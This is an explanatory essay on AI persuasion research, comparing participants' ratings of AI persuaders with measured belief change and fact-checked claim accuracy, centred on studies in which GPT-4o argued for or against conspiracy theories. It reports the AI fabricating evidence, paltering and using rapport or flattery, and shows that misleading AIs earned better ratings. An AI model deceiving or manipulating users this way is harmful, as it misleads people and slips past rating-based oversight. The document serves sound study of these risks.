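# How people rate AI persuaders, compared with how far the AI moved them and how accurate it was

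## What these experiments measure

In an AI persuasion experiment, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) tries to change a participant's opinion, usually in a typed conversation that lasts a few minutes. The persuader is the AI or, in some studies, the human who argues with the participant. Many of these experiments record how far opinions moved, how accurate the persuader's factual claims were, and how participants judged the persuader afterwards, for instance how biased or informative they found it.

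User ratings matter partly because any company that runs a chatbot can easily collect them, whereas checking thousands of factual claims takes money and a method. If people marked an AI down whenever it misled them, low ratings would help identify misleading AIs. But if they rate a misleading AI as highly as an accurate one, a good rating is no evidence of accuracy. To tell which is the case, one has to know how each number is measured.

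### One experiment from start to finish

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a procedure whose main steps other groups share. A participant, a US adult from an online survey panel, names a conspiracy theory they feel unsure about and gives reasons for and against it. A language model condenses the answer into a one-sentence claim, and the participant gives a first opinion rating on a slider from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people whose rating is strictly between 25 and 75 continue, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

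Software then randomly assigns each participant to an AI instructed to argue either that the theory is true ("bunking") or that it is false ("debunking"). With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start in age, politics, trust in AI and everything else, so a later difference between them most likely comes from the conversation.

The chat opens with the participant's own explanation, so the AI responds to the reasons that person gave. The participant can send up to ten messages and may leave after the second. Immediately after the chat, they set the same slider again and then answer questions about the AI, such as how strong its arguments were and how biased it seemed.

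The debriefing comes only after that. Participants who talked to the bunking AI read a notice that it may have used false or fabricated information, and they confirm that they have understood it. They then talk to a fresh copy of a model that is given the whole earlier transcript, including the persuader's secret instructions, and is instructed to rebut each false claim. Afterward, they give a third slider rating. This order matters for interpreting the ratings of the AI, because participants judge it before anyone tells them that it may have lied. They do have some warning, though, because they are told in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate.

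Participants play no part in the fact-check. A program splits the AI's messages into separate claims, discards opinions, advice and vague generalities, and passes the rest to a language model with live web access, which scores each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a similar automated checker and compared a sample of its scores with those of professional fact-checkers. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly. That is good enough for comparing averages over many conversations, but less reliable for judging any single claim.

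### The basic measures, with an invented example

Suppose eight people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should close its centre to cars". Four of them (A to D) then talk to an AI that argues for the closure. The other four (E to H) are the control group and have no persuasive conversation. All eight then rate their agreement again.

| Participant | Before | After | Attitude change |
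|---|---|---|---|
| A (met the AI) | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| B (met the AI) | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| C (met the AI) | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| D (met the AI) | 35 | 44 | +9 |
| **Average, A to D** | **45** | **56** | **+11** |
| E (control) | 45 | 47 | +2 |
| F (control) | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| G (control) | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| H (control) | 45 | 48 | +3 |
| **Average, E to H** | **45** | **47** | **+2** |

Attitude change is the second rating minus the first. It averages 11 points among those who met the AI. But the control group's ratings also rose, although nobody tried to persuade them, perhaps because they read the statement more carefully the second time. The persuasive effect removes this rise. It is the average final rating of those who met the persuader minus the average final rating of the control group, here 56 − 47 = 9 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues define it this way and rely on random assignment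 to make the groups' starting ratings equal.

Not every study has such a group. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier work with the same method had found essentially no change in people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, so their figures are attitude changes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared the AI with a set of cards that also favoured one side, which is a harder baseline to beat. The "effects" reported from these designs are different quantities and are not directly comparable.

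Claim accuracy is measured from the transcript. If the AI made five checkable claims to participant A and the fact-checker scored them 90, 85, 80, 65 and 30, the average score is 70. Hackenburg and colleagues count claims scoring above 50 as accurate, so four out of five, or 80%, are accurate. They would count a claim scoring 45 as inaccurate, while Costello and colleagues count a claim as false only below 40. Information density is the number of checkable claims in a conversation, here 5. An AI with the same 80% accuracy and a density of 25 would have made five inaccurate claims to the participant instead of one, a difference that neither the average score nor the share of accurate claims reflects.

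Participant ratings are simpler to calculate. If A to D rate the AI's trustworthiness as 4, 5, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, its average rating is 4. The control group gives no ratings because its members never encountered the AI. A rating is therefore only meaningful when compared with that of another persuader, which can be the same model arguing the other side, a different model, or a human.

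### Standardised differences and confidence intervals

Studies use different rating scales, and a half-point gap means much more on a scale from 1 to 5 than on one from 0 to 100. The standardised difference, written d or g, makes such gaps comparable by dividing the gap between two group averages by the spread of individual scores. Suppose one AI gets an average trust rating of 4.0 and another gets 3.6, and individual ratings typically lie about 0.8 from their group's average (the standard deviation). Then d = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average participant in the first group gives a higher score than about 69% of the second group, though the groups still overlap a great deal. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

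The letter g usually marks a version with a small correction for small samples. The choice of which spread to divide by matters more. For opinions, Costello and colleagues divide by the spread of the first ratings, and they include only people whose first ratings were between 25 and 75. This narrows the spread, so a shift of ten points produces a larger g than it would in a sample that also included convinced believers and sceptics. They also report a variant, dz, which divides the average change by the spread of the individual changes. Because both measures depend on these spreads, opinion shifts are easier to read in plain points, and standardised differences are most useful for ratings.

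Any average from a sample depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. With 100 people in each group, the interval around the 0.4-point gap above would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. With 25 people in each group, it would run from slightly below zero to about 0.85, and we could not confidently conclude that people rate the first AI higher.

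Intervals matter just as much when a study reports "no significant difference" between two AIs' ratings, which can mean that the ratings were close or that the study was too small to tell. The end of the interval farther from zero shows how large a gap the data allow. If the interval for the difference runs from −0.15 to 0.05, the data are hard to reconcile with a gap larger than 0.15 in either direction. An interval from −0.6 to 0.5 is compatible with a gap as large as 0.6, so the study has shown very little.

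### Why the measures can come apart

Accuracy, persuasion and good ratings may not go together. Costello and colleagues gave reasons on both sides before testing this. An AI arguing for the truth should have an advantage, because people are not especially gullible, they tend to prefer strong arguments to weak ones, and true positions have more and better evidence behind them. On the other hand, an argument may only need claims that look like facts. An AI allowed to make things up can always produce the most convincing evidence imaginable, and a participant in a short chat has little chance to look anything up. Participants also never see the fact-checker's scores, which are produced later.

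An AI may also persuade people by using true claims to create a false impression, which is called paltering. In the invented example, it could cite a real rise in takings at shops on a street that closed to cars, but leave out that takings rose just as much on the streets that stayed open. A fact-checker who assesses claims one at a time would rate this claim accurate. Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion it supports. Claim accuracy measures only local truth, which limits what any comparison between ratings and accuracy can establish.

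Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, note that a person can find an argument compelling and still keep their original view. They therefore asked participants separately how strongly they still held their initial position and how much they thought the conversation had changed their mind. Even the second question measures how much participants felt they had moved, which may differ from the change in their slider ratings from before to after the conversation.

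An AI's manner might earn it a warmer rating than its content deserves. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists politeness, flattery and mirroring of the user among the features that build trust and rapport, and notes that rapport can make people more receptive to both good reasons and manipulation. The timing of the rating might also raise it. Participants rate the AI after the conversation, and someone it has just persuaded may think well of its arguments because they now agree with it.

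### Persuasion and manipulation

An AI can persuade people without doing so fairly. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or behaviour that a person could in theory resist, and they distinguish two forms. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's own decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that instils false beliefs.

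El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by the process used to influence someone, not by the result. Someone may use good reasons to persuade a parent to give a child a nutritious meal that the child is allergic to. The outcome is harmful, but no one was manipulated. On this account, manipulation does harm even when things turn out well, because it bypasses the person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client about their body in the same session.

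Akbulut and colleagues applied this distinction to AI testing. They say rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. They measure the process by counting manipulative cues in the AI's messages, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, and separately measure the outcome as changes in belief and behaviour. Claim accuracy covers only one part of the definition of manipulation, the misrepresentation of information, so it can miss an appeal to guilt, which may contain no claim to fact-check.

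That gap is one reason to consider asking the participant. The participant's reasoning is at stake, and if manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect the user's autonomy, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), then it seems odd to reach a verdict without asking the user. Participants also know things that a transcript does not contain. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, observes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or an innocent remark, and that the words alone don't show which. People do sometimes notice manipulation. Klenk's examples include house buyers who know why the estate agent has filled the place with the smell of fresh cookies, and customers worn down by a subscription that is deliberately tiresome to cancel. A well-chosen question could detect manipulation of this sort.

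The main doubt about participants' ratings is that people may not notice influence that works on them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) treats manipulation as a "success concept": it has taken place only if the influence worked and stayed hidden. On that view, people whom an AI has manipulated would have no complaint to make. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls hidden influence the most influential view in the field but sees problems in tying manipulation so closely to covertness, and Klenk rejects the view because of cases like the cookies. Participants would still struggle to judge manipulation by Klenk's own criterion, which counts an influence as manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't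 explain why the influencer chose it. They can't tell from a chat window why a message was chosen. The problem is even plainer with false claims, since only participants who recognise a claim as false have a reason to hold it against the AI.

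## The rating questions and how to compare answers with accuracy

Whether a rating can reflect an AI's false claims depends first on what the researchers asked. Most asked about the AI's manner or the quality of its arguments, and few asked about errors or lies.

### What participants were asked

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), another version of the conspiracy paper described above, gives the wording of five questions. Four of them are about the AI participants had just talked to, GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues asked four questions in their 2025 political experiments, which used 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected seven ratings of each conversation partner, which was either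 a human or an AI such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The advisor in the first experiment was GPT-4.5. Participants rated the advisor once, after the fifth conversation.

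| Study | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | "How would you rate the quality/strength of arguments presented by the AI?" | 1 (extremely weak) to 5 (extremely strong) |
| | "To what extent did the AI provide information you had not heard before?" | 1 (no new information) to 10 |
| | "How unbiased (meaning impartial and objective) did you view the AI to be?" | Five points, extremely unbiased to extremely biased |
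| | "How collaborative (vs. adversarial) did you view the AI to be?" | Five points, extremely adversarial to extremely collaborative |
| | "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" (before and after the chat) | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | "It was enjoyable." | 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) |
| | "I feel like I learned a lot." | same |
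| | "My conversation partner made strong arguments." | same |
| | "I felt understood by my conversation partner." | same |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Seven ratings, including argument strength, learning, feeling understood, enjoyment and how human the partner seemed | 0 to 100 |
| Jones and colleagues | "How persuasive did you find the advisor?" | 1 (very unpersuasive) to 7 (very persuasive) |
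| | "How likeable did you find the advisor?" | 1 (very unlikable) to 7 (very likable) |
| | How likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation | 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely) |
| | How often the advisor had got things wrong | 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often) |
| | How likely it was that the advisor was mistaken or misinformed | 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely) |
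| | How likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer | 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely) |

No question in the table contains the word "manipulate". Costello and colleagues asked only about quality, manner or trust, as did Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025. The last three questions from Jones and colleagues come closer to asking about manipulation, because they separate how often the advisor was wrong from whether it was mistaken or instructed to mislead. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also recorded whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". These questions cover deception but not appeals to guilt or false urgency, so participants who noticed those tactics could not report them.

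Participants in the fundraising part of that 2026 study did answer 14 questions about tactics, two for each of seven ways to get people to donate, including emotional activation, escalating commitments and anticipated regret. Some of these tactics resemble manipulative cues, but a participant who reports that the fundraiser stirred their emotions hasn't said whether they thought it was fair.

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation and collected participants' general impressions of the model. But the survey items in their appendix are about AI in general and participants' own skills and attitudes, such as "I think AI technology is positive for humanity". Participants saw these items only at the end, so researchers can compare groups but can't calculate how much any one person's attitude to AI changed.

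Researchers could also ask participants whether the persuasion was ethical. Baker and Martinson's TARES test, a checklist for advertising and public relations, has five principles: truthfulness, authenticity, respect, equity and social responsibility. Each could become a rating question. Participants are well placed to judge whether the AI treated them with respect, but would often need outside information to judge whether it was truthful.

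### What the questions leave out

An AI can score highly for new information by making it up. The question from Costello and colleagues covers only whether participants had heard the information before, so a leaked memo that the AI invented would count as new. An accurate AI that repeats well-known evidence may score lower. "I feel like I learned a lot" sounds more demanding, because strictly speaking a person can't learn something false, but participants can only report feeling that they learned.

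Ratings of argument strength have a similar problem. If the leaked memo existed, it might be excellent evidence, so a participant who calls the argument strong may be judging the reasoning correctly. Their mistake is believing that the memo exists, which the rating doesn't measure.

Answers to the bias question are hard to interpret, partly because participants can only notice an omission if they already know the missing fact. In the earlier example of shops on a car-free street, they couldn't learn from the chat that takings had risen just as much elsewhere. It is also unclear which answer is correct. Costello and colleagues instructed both the bunking AI and the debunking AI to argue for one side, so neither was impartial, however accurate its claims were. Participants who rate the two as equally biased haven't necessarily missed anything.

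Ratings of enjoyment, likeability and collaboration mostly reflect the AI's manner, but they can also depend on which side it takes. Costello and colleagues point out that their participants chose theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement while the bunking AI supported it. That alone could make the bunking AI seem more collaborative.

Participants answer the general trust question twice, so researchers can subtract each person's starting level. But the question is about AI technologies as a class, so someone could think poorly of the AI in the experiment and still trust ChatGPT as much as before.

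Jones and colleagues asked about errors directly, but even their question doesn't quite match claim accuracy. They count an advisor as accurate if it argues for the right answer, whether or not its reasoning is good. In one example they give, a human advisor argued for the right answer with bad reasoning and persuaded the participant. In some of their experiments, participants also saw the correct answer after each conversation, so their error ratings largely reflect whether they remembered it. Only the versions without this feedback test whether people can detect errors on their own.

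The question about lying is even narrower. A participant may decide that an outdated figure was an honest mistake, but a fact-checker would still mark it down. Both can miss paltering, which misleads people using only true claims.

What participants do just before rating the AI may also affect their ratings. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues showed participants their old and new opinion scores and asked them to write why the scores differed before they rated the conversation. Someone who has just read that they moved 20 points, and explained why, may well conclude that the arguments must have been strong.

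### Conditions, conversations and persons

Even with a good rating question, the result can depend on whether researchers compare the average ratings of different AIs, the ratings of individual conversations, or each person's ratings across conversations. Suppose two people each have two conversations with AI 1, and two others each have two with AI 2. After each conversation, they rate their trust from 0 to 100.

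| Participant | AI | More accurate conversation | Less accurate conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | AI 1 | accuracy 90, trust 70 | accuracy 80, trust 50 |
| Q | AI 1 | accuracy 90, trust 60 | accuracy 80, trust 60 |
| R | AI 2 | accuracy 70, trust 80 | accuracy 60, trust 60 |
| S | AI 2 | accuracy 70, trust 70 | accuracy 60, trust 70 |

In the condition averages, the less accurate AI has the higher trust rating. AI 1 averages 85 for accuracy and 60 for trust, while AI 2 averages 65 for accuracy and 70 for trust.

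At the level of individual conversations, participants seem to give higher trust ratings when the AI is more accurate. For both AIs, the more accurate conversations scored ten points higher on accuracy than the less accurate ones. Their average trust rating was also ten points higher (65 versus 55 for AI 1, and 75 versus 65 for AI 2).

Only half of the participants, P and R, rated the more accurate conversation higher, each by 20 points. Q and S gave both conversations the same rating.

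This could happen if AI 2 had a warmer manner that raised all of its ratings by more than its false claims lowered them. A single correlation would hide the pattern. The correlation between accuracy and trust is −0.26 across all eight conversations, but +0.71 after subtracting each AI's own averages, which leaves only the differences between conversations with the same AI. A company that used average ratings to choose between the two AIs would choose the less accurate one. Once it had chosen an AI, it could use low ratings to help find the conversations that most needed fact-checking.

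Studies differ in which levels they can test. Comparisons between conditions have the advantage of random assignment, but a gap in ratings may not be due to accuracy, because the conditions may differ in other ways. For example, the bunking and debunking AIs differed in how accurate their claims were, but they also argued opposite sides. Participants might dislike inaccuracy and still prefer the bunking AI because it agreed with them.

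A cleaner test would keep the side fixed and change only the accuracy. Costello and colleagues came close in a later study, where they told the model to use only accurate arguments. But that study used a separate sample, so participants weren't randomly assigned between it and the earlier study. The model also failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations.

Conversations within one condition differ in ways that the experiment did not randomise. A well-informed participant may ask harder questions, which could lead the AI to make claims that are more likely to be wrong, and may also rate it more harshly. Accuracy and ratings could then be correlated because of what participants already knew, even if they didn't notice any particular errors.

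The accuracy of a single conversation is also a noisy measure, especially when the persuader makes few claims. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The elite debaters' count reportedly rose by 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching, which implies that they made only about three before it. One false claim changes the share of false claims by 33 percentage points when there are three claims, but by less than three points when there are 37.

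Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the accuracy scores),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't measurement error. With a reliability of 0.6 for both measures, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. So a weak correlation doesn't by itself show that participants noticed nothing. A correlation very close to zero is harder to explain away, unless one of the measures is extremely unreliable.

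To study differences between people, researchers need several rated conversations from each participant. Costello and colleagues had only one per person, so a low rating in their data could reflect a harsh judge or a bad conversation. Jones and colleagues held five conversations with each participant but collected only one set of ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study is better suited, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Their statistical model of opinion change gives each participant their own baseline. Applied to ratings, the same method can separate people who rate everyone generously from people who liked a particular partner.

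### The ranking probability

A gap between two averages may still tell us little about any one rating. The ranking probability makes this easier to see. Take one random participant from each of two groups. How likely is it that the one from the first group gave the higher rating? If the ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, the answer is

ranking probability = Φ(d/√2),

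where d is the standardised difference between the groups and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

The formula comes from picking one random participant from each group and subtracting the second participant's rating from the first's. On average, this gap equals the difference between the group averages, which is d standard deviations. Because both ratings vary, the gap has twice the variance of a single rating, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. The first participant gives the higher rating when the gap is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d/√2).

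A standardised difference of 0.2 gives a ranking probability of about 56%, 0.5 gives 64% and 0.8 gives 71%. At d = 0.5, the average member of one group scores higher than 69% of the other group (Section 1). The ranking probability of 64% is lower because a randomly chosen person may score well below their group's average.

Real ratings don't fit the assumptions perfectly, because five-point scales produce many ties and ratings often pile up at one end. If the spreads differ, the gap between the averages should be divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. The formula is also wrong for two ratings by the same person, because they aren't independent. For those, if the individual changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that a person's rating rises is Φ(dz), where dz is the variant introduced earlier.

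If we have the individual ratings, we can calculate the ranking probability without assuming anything about their distribution. In the invented example, AI 1 and AI 2 have four ratings each, which makes 16 possible pairs. AI 2 has the higher rating in 11 pairs, AI 1 has the higher rating in one, and the two tie in four. Counting each tie as half, the ranking probability for AI 2 is 13/16, or 81%. The formula gives almost the same result, with d = 1.22. Someone who guessed that the lower-rated conversation came from the less accurate AI would be right only 19% of the time, much worse than tossing a coin.

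If the probability is near 50%, one rating is almost useless for telling the AIs apart, but thousands of ratings may still be useful. If a company averages n independent ratings for each AI, the chance that the averages are in the same order as the true averages is Φ(d√(n/2)). With d = 0.2, this is 56% for one rating each and 92% for 100 ratings each. But if people slightly prefer the less accurate AI, collecting more ratings will only make the company more certain of the wrong choice.

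### Perceived and actual effectiveness

Communication researchers faced a related problem long before AI chatbots. Someone planning a health campaign may show draft messages to a test audience, ask how convincing each one is, and run the one rated highest. These ratings measure perceived message effectiveness, whereas actual message effectiveness is the change a message produces in opinions or behaviour. The argument-strength questions and Jones and colleagues' question about persuasiveness measure the perceived effectiveness of AI messages.

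The useful test for a campaign planner is whether the higher-rated of two messages also persuades more people. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. O'Keefe's 2018 review examined how often the ratings pick the more persuasive message and concluded that they were a poor guide. Other communication researchers replied that the ratings were a valid and efficient measure.

Ratings can help someone choose between two messages only if the average ratings put the messages in the same order as their measured effects. A correlation across individual people doesn't show this. Suppose that people who find an anti-smoking message convincing also report stronger anti-smoking attitudes. That correlation could exist even if the message had no effect, because people who already agree with a message tend to like it.

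A rating of an AI persuader's argument strength could perfectly predict how much it persuades people and still not show whether its claims were true. False claims could even raise the rating if they helped persuade the person giving it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about their fundraising study, where participants rated the AI above human canvassers on every tactic. They suggest that the higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

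Researchers can check for this by including questions that a good general impression shouldn't affect in the same way. When the same researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, its ratings for argument strength and learning fell by about 12 points, while its rating for seeming human rose by 7.5 points. Participants therefore distinguished between these qualities rather than simply moving every slider in the same direction, but they could do so without knowing whether the AI's arguments were true.

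## The same AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the same model argued for conspiracy theories in the bunking group and against them in the debunking group. Participants in both groups therefore rated persuaders with the same fluency and general knowledge. The persuaders differed mainly in which side they took and how often they made false claims.

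The July 2026 version of the paper covers four studies with 3,996 US adults. The first three, with 2,724 participants in total, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Study 1 used a version without safeguards, Study 2 used the standard version, and Study 3 used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate claims. Study 4 used four newer models. Except in Study 3, the AI was allowed to lie and invent evidence whichever side it argued, so it made some false claims when debunking too.

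One participant in Study 2 wrote that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, and rated this claim 49 out of 100. GPT-4o endorsed the claim and made up evidence for it. By the end of the conversation, the participant was calling for people to stand up to those in power and rated the claim 99. In a second conversation, the AI explained that the trails are condensation from aircraft, which brought the rating down to 10. Most participants' ratings changed much less.

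### Belief and accuracy

| | Study 1 (no safeguards) | Study 2 (standard) | Study 3 (told to be accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Change in belief, bunking | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief, debunking | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Average claim accuracy, bunking | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Average claim accuracy, debunking | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| Share of claims false, bunking | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
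| Share of claims false, debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

In Study 1, the AI moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it. The two effects differed by 1.5 points (confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0). Study 2 gave much the same result with the standard model, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. In both studies, the AI argued for its assigned side in at least 97% of conversations, according to a language model that judged its first substantive reply.

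The accuracy figures cover only checkable claims relevant to the participant's theory, about 12 or 13 per conversation. If both AIs made about the same number of these, the bunking AI made three or four false claims per conversation in Study 1 and about three in Study 2, while the debunking AI made one or two in Study 1 and fewer than one in Study 2. The January 2026 version of the paper reported higher average accuracy in Study 1, 70 for bunking and 79 for debunking.

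In place of a control group, the study assumes that belief would not have changed without the AI. This assumption rests partly on a 2024 debunking study by three of the same researchers. The journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the 2024 study's data, though the researchers say a reanalysis upholds its findings, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The comparison of ratings doesn't depend on this assumption, because it compares two randomly assigned groups that both talked with an AI.

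### How participants rated the two AIs

Participants rated the less accurate AI higher on three of the four questions about it. In the table, a ranking probability above 50% means the bunking AI tended to get the higher rating. Each probability is Φ(d/√2), calculated from the published value of d.

| Rating | Bunking AI, Study 1 | Debunking AI, Study 1 | d, Study 1 | Ranking probability, Study 1 | d, Study 2 | Ranking probability, Study 2 |
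|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument strength (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 | 0.33 | 59% | 0.28 | 58% |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 | 0.37 | 60% | 0.38 | 61% |
| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 62% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Bias (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 49% | 0.03 | 51% |

For argument strength in Study 1, d/√2 is 0.33/1.414 = 0.233, and 59% of a normal distribution lies below that value. The 59% is approximate because averages near 4 on a five-point scale mean that many pairs of participants gave the same answer.

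A single rating is therefore weak evidence of which AI a person met, and a higher rating makes it more likely that they met the less accurate one. Someone who guessed that the AI with the lower argument-strength rating was the less accurate one would be right about 41% of the time. Using more ratings makes the mistake more likely. A company that averaged 100 argument-strength ratings for each AI would rank the bunking AI first about 99% of the time.

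The fact-checker's scores separate the two AIs much better. The accuracy gap was 0.80 standard deviations in Study 1 and 1.28 in Study 2. If those figures describe the average scores of whole conversations, as their size suggests, a random debunking conversation would score higher on accuracy than a random bunking conversation about 71% of the time in Study 1 and 82% in Study 2. So participants could in principle have noticed a sizeable difference in accuracy between the transcripts.

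Participants in Study 1 did not see the two AIs as very different in bias. With 1,092 participants split roughly evenly between the AIs, the confidence interval for d runs from about −0.17 to 0.07. Even at −0.17, if we paired random participants from the two groups, the less accurate AI would be rated less biased in only about 55% of pairs. Rating the AIs similarly isn't necessarily a mistake, because both had instructions to argue for one side.

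In Study 1, trust in AI technologies in general rose by 0.52 points on a 1-to-7 scale after bunking and by 0.37 after debunking. The gap between the groups was small (g = 0.09, or a ranking probability of about 53%), and Costello and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance. The gap was the same size in Study 2 but not quite statistically significant. I would put little weight on it. It seems more telling that trust rose at all among people whose AI had just given them several false claims.

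The ratings were no better as a guide to persuasion. Participants in Study 1 rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger, but the two AIs had similar average effects, and the debunking AI produced more of the very large shifts. It moved 16% of its participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the bunking AI. Bunking left many people thinking the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to largely give it up.

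### Did participants simply prefer the AI that agreed with them?

Costello and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to inferring anything about accuracy from these ratings, which is that only the bunking AI agreed with what participants half believed. People may like being agreed with so much that they forgive a few dubious claims or never look for them.

Participants began at 55 on average, only slightly on the side of belief. By the time they rated the AI, the conversation had moved the average to about 69 after bunking and 43 after debunking. The bunking group was then 19 points on its AI's side of the midpoint of 50, and the debunking group only 7. If people rate an AI by how much they agree with it at the end of the chat, the bunking AI had a considerable advantage, larger than the starting ratings suggest.

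Agreement explains some of the ratings better than others. It fits the gap in collaboration very well, since an AI that disputes what someone half believes will seem more adversarial, however polite it is. It could also explain the gap in argument strength. It is less clear why agreement would make information seem new, since evidence for a theory that someone already finds plausible might be more familiar to them. A likelier explanation is that the bunking AI could invent evidence nobody had heard before, while the debunking AI often had to repeat the official account. Costello and colleagues similarly suggest that bunking may seem more informative because it violates people's expectations.

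The bias ratings are also evidence against the idea that participants rated the AI more favorably overall because it agreed with them. If they had, we would expect them to suspect the debunking AI of bias, and they could have shown their liking for the bunking AI by calling it impartial. Neither happened to any noticeable extent. Participants' trust in AI also rose after debunking, which would be odd if they resented being contradicted.

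So agreement probably explains part of the preference for the bunking AI, but I doubt it explains all of it. A more direct test would look at participants who leaned against their theory from the start, with a rating of 30, for example, because the debunking AI was the one agreeing with them. If agreement drives the ratings, the bunking AI's lead should shrink or reverse in this group. Others could check this using the processed data the researchers have published. The test would be imperfect, because even these participants had chosen the theory and given reasons for it.

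Another approach would be to use conspiracy theories that are true. The bunking AI would then support what the participant already half believed and could do so accurately, while the debunking AI would have to mislead. The existing studies include too few true theories for this comparison. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. That 2% is about 80 people across all four studies, split between two conditions and several models.

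Because participants were randomly assigned, the higher ratings can be attributed to the bunking AI, but not to any one of its features, since agreement, novelty, false claims and a false conclusion all came together. Which feature was responsible matters a great deal for judging whether people can notice inaccuracy at all, but not for a company that hopes to catch a misleading AI through low ratings, because the misleading AI got the better ratings either way.

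Comparing Studies 1 and 2 gives slight evidence on whether participants rewarded accuracy. The bunking AI's accuracy barely changed between them (65.0 and 67.5), but the debunking AI's rose from 77.2 to 87.0. The debunking AI argued for the same side in both, so agreement was roughly constant. If participants rewarded accuracy, its ratings should have moved closer to the bunking AI's. The gap narrowed from 0.42 to 0.28 on collaboration and from 0.33 to 0.28 on argument strength, but did not change on new information. With samples of this size, differences of about 0.1 between the studies could easily be chance. The studies also recruited their participants separately and used different versions of the model. Participants may have rewarded accuracy a little, but not enough to reverse the order of the two AIs.

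### When the AI had to be accurate

In Study 3, which the researchers did not preregister, telling the AI to argue accurately hardly affected debunking but cut the bunking effect from 11.9 points to 4.6.

Part of that drop came from the 14.8% of bunking conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the effect in Study 2. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to the failures to comply, but by rough arithmetic these failures explain about 3 of the 7 points lost. The remaining loss came from conversations where the AI argued as instructed but without most of its false claims, which suggests that those claims accounted for some of the earlier persuasion.

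In their supplement, Costello and colleagues report that participants in Study 3 still rated the bunking AI as slightly more informative and collaborative than the debunking AI, but that some of its advantages were smaller than before. Trust in AI again rose a little more after bunking than after debunking.

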